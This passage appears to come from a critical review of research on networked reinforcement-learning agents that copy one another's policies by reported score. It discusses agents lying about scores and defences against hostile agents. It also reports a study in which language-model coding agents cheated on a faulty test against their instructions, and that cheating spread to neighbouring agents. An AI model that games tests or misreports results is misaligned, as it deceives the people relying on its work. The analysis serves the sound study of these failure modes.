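Benjamin and Abate did not compare their networks with any of these servers, or with decentralised agents that pool information by averaging. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) builds on algorithms of this kind. Each agent updates its value estimates from its own rewards, then averages them with its neighbours' estimates. Under certain assumptions, all the agents end up with the same estimates, based on the average reward of the whole team. Testing such agents would show whether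 networked agents need to select policies or could do as well by pooling what they have learned.

### False scores

In the simulations, agents always report their scores honestly. Suppose an agent can choose between 30 policies with honestly reported scores of 6 and one whose sender falsely claims the maximum of 10. The adoption rule would make it copy the liar's policy 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 65% of the time at 1 and 3% of the time at 100. The temperature never rises above 1 in the neural-network experiments. The low temperatures that help good policies spread therefore also give liars a lot of influence.

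An agent that copies a policy discards its own, so if everyone copies the liar, nobody keeps the better policy. The agents can discover how badly the new policy performs when they next measure their scores, but by then they have nothing better to return to. The liar can also claim a score of 10 again. Agents could protect themselves by keeping their old policies and going back to them if a new one performed much worse than its sender claimed.

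Some agents would have a reason to lie. In the target task, an agent at a target earns more when others join it, so it gains by exaggerating the score of any policy that leads there. As in Aumann's objection to announcing "stag", the sender wants others to believe the message whether or not it is true. The lie does little harm if all targets are equally good, but otherwise it could draw the population to a worse one. In tasks that reward spreading out, an agent that has found an uncrowded place may prefer not to share its policy.

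The disperse experiment, which Benjamin and Abate take as evidence that agents have an incentive to communicate, compares a population where everyone communicates with one where nobody does. But whether an agent has an incentive to share its policy depends on what happens if it alone stops sharing, and it could still benefit from listening to its neighbours. Letting a few agents listen without broadcasting would test whether policy sharing can survive among self-interested agents.

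Benjamin suggests that future work on hostile agents could build on *power regularisation*, which aims to limit the harm that misaligned agents can do through communication. His robustness tests cover failed updates and lost messages. These are less dangerous than hostile agents because an agent that receives no message keeps its own policy, while one that receives a false score may replace a good policy with a bad one.

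Studies of other cooperative learners suggest that hostile agents are a serious danger. Lee and Panagou report that even one hostile agent can badly degrade or destabilise learning. They also cite a result that learning the best policies is generally impossible when some agents may behave arbitrarily. A common defence is to discard the most extreme values before averaging the rest.

This defence is harder to use when agents copy by score, because the best policies also have extreme scores. Suppose an agent hears 250 scores and ignores the top 12. Up to 12 liars could no longer win by reporting higher scores than every honest agent, but they could still win with believable scores. If nobody lied and the policies' quality followed a bell curve, the best remaining policy would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, down from 2.8 without the rule.

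Lee and Panagou's own method protects messages from tampering in transit. Neighbours relay one another's messages, so an agent can compare copies that arrive by different routes. For learners with a simple form of value estimate, they prove that learning ends at the same point as it would without an attack, if the network has enough alternative routes and the attacker can alter only a limited number of messages. The proof assumes that the agents themselves are honest. If a sender lies about its score, comparing copies won't reveal the lie because they all contain it.

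### When honest scores reward the wrong behaviour

Copying can also spread bad behaviour even when no agent lies, if the reward doesn't match what the designer wants. In the push-object task, for example, agents can score well by staying beside the object without moving it. If an agent that does this scores higher than its neighbours, they will copy its policy even though the object never reaches an edge.

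Language-model agents can pick up unwanted behaviour from one another too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work.

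On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In teams of 256 where agents had no earlier work to look at, only 2 of 159 cheated.

Approval made cheating spread more easily, but cheating could spread without it. In experiments with smaller teams, agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled as accepted in the shared record. The large networks had no such labels, yet cheating still spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated anyway. The visible code may have helped cheating spread by showing agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed.

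Vaid's results support the general concern that behaviour which passes a flawed test can spread between neighbours. They don't predict how often this would happen in Benjamin and Abate's populations, because Vaid's agents did not copy policies by score and their networks did not change during the experiments. The results also varied greatly by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

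Honest neighbours could slow the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents in Vaid's networks warned that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. Benjamin and Abate's agents can send a policy and its score but can't warn that the score is misleading.

### Identical agents in small worlds

Benjamin and Abate's agents are identical and can use one another's policies, but robots with different motors or drivers with different destinations might not be able to. Lee and Panagou describe averaging algorithms that allow for some of these differences, because agents share value estimates but can have different rewards and keep their own policies.

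The simulated agents also gather experience, update, measure their scores and communicate at the same times. If they didn't, their scores would be harder to compare. Suppose 40% of the population is at a target when one agent measures its score there, and 60% when another does so later. If both follow the same policy of staying put, the first scores about 4 and the second about 6. Agents would then favour the later score even though the policies are identical.

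Benjamin acknowledges that real agents might not keep their learning loops synchronised. He takes the tests with failed updates and lost messages as signs that this may not be a serious problem in practice, but those tests did not include agents that measured their scores at different times.

Benjamin also recognises that the grids lack the complexity of real applications. Population size may be less of a concern. In preliminary tests with 25 to 250 agents on the small grids, networked populations of 50 or more generally did equally well, and he does not expect much larger populations to behave very differently.

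Large and consistent gaps between networked and independent learners are unlikely to be luck, but the runs are only weak evidence for small differences between one broadcast radius and the next. If two populations in the cooperative experiments were equally good, the chance that all five runs of the first would beat all five of the second is 1 in 252. With ten runs each, as in most of the other experiments, it is about 1 in 185,000.

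More runs with the same code and settings would not show whether the results depend on those choices. Other researchers have had agents process the population's distribution as an image, using a neural network designed for images. Benjamin tried this too but could not find a version that learned reliably, which is one sign that the results might depend on such choices.

Benjamin and Abate wrote all three papers on these networks, and neither the papers nor the thesis reports a replication by another group. When Benjamin submitted the thesis in late 2025, a conference had accepted the paper on neural networks and the other two were under review at a journal. Another group could test the findings more rigorously by writing its own code and tuning each kind of learner separately, instead of using settings that favour networked agents.
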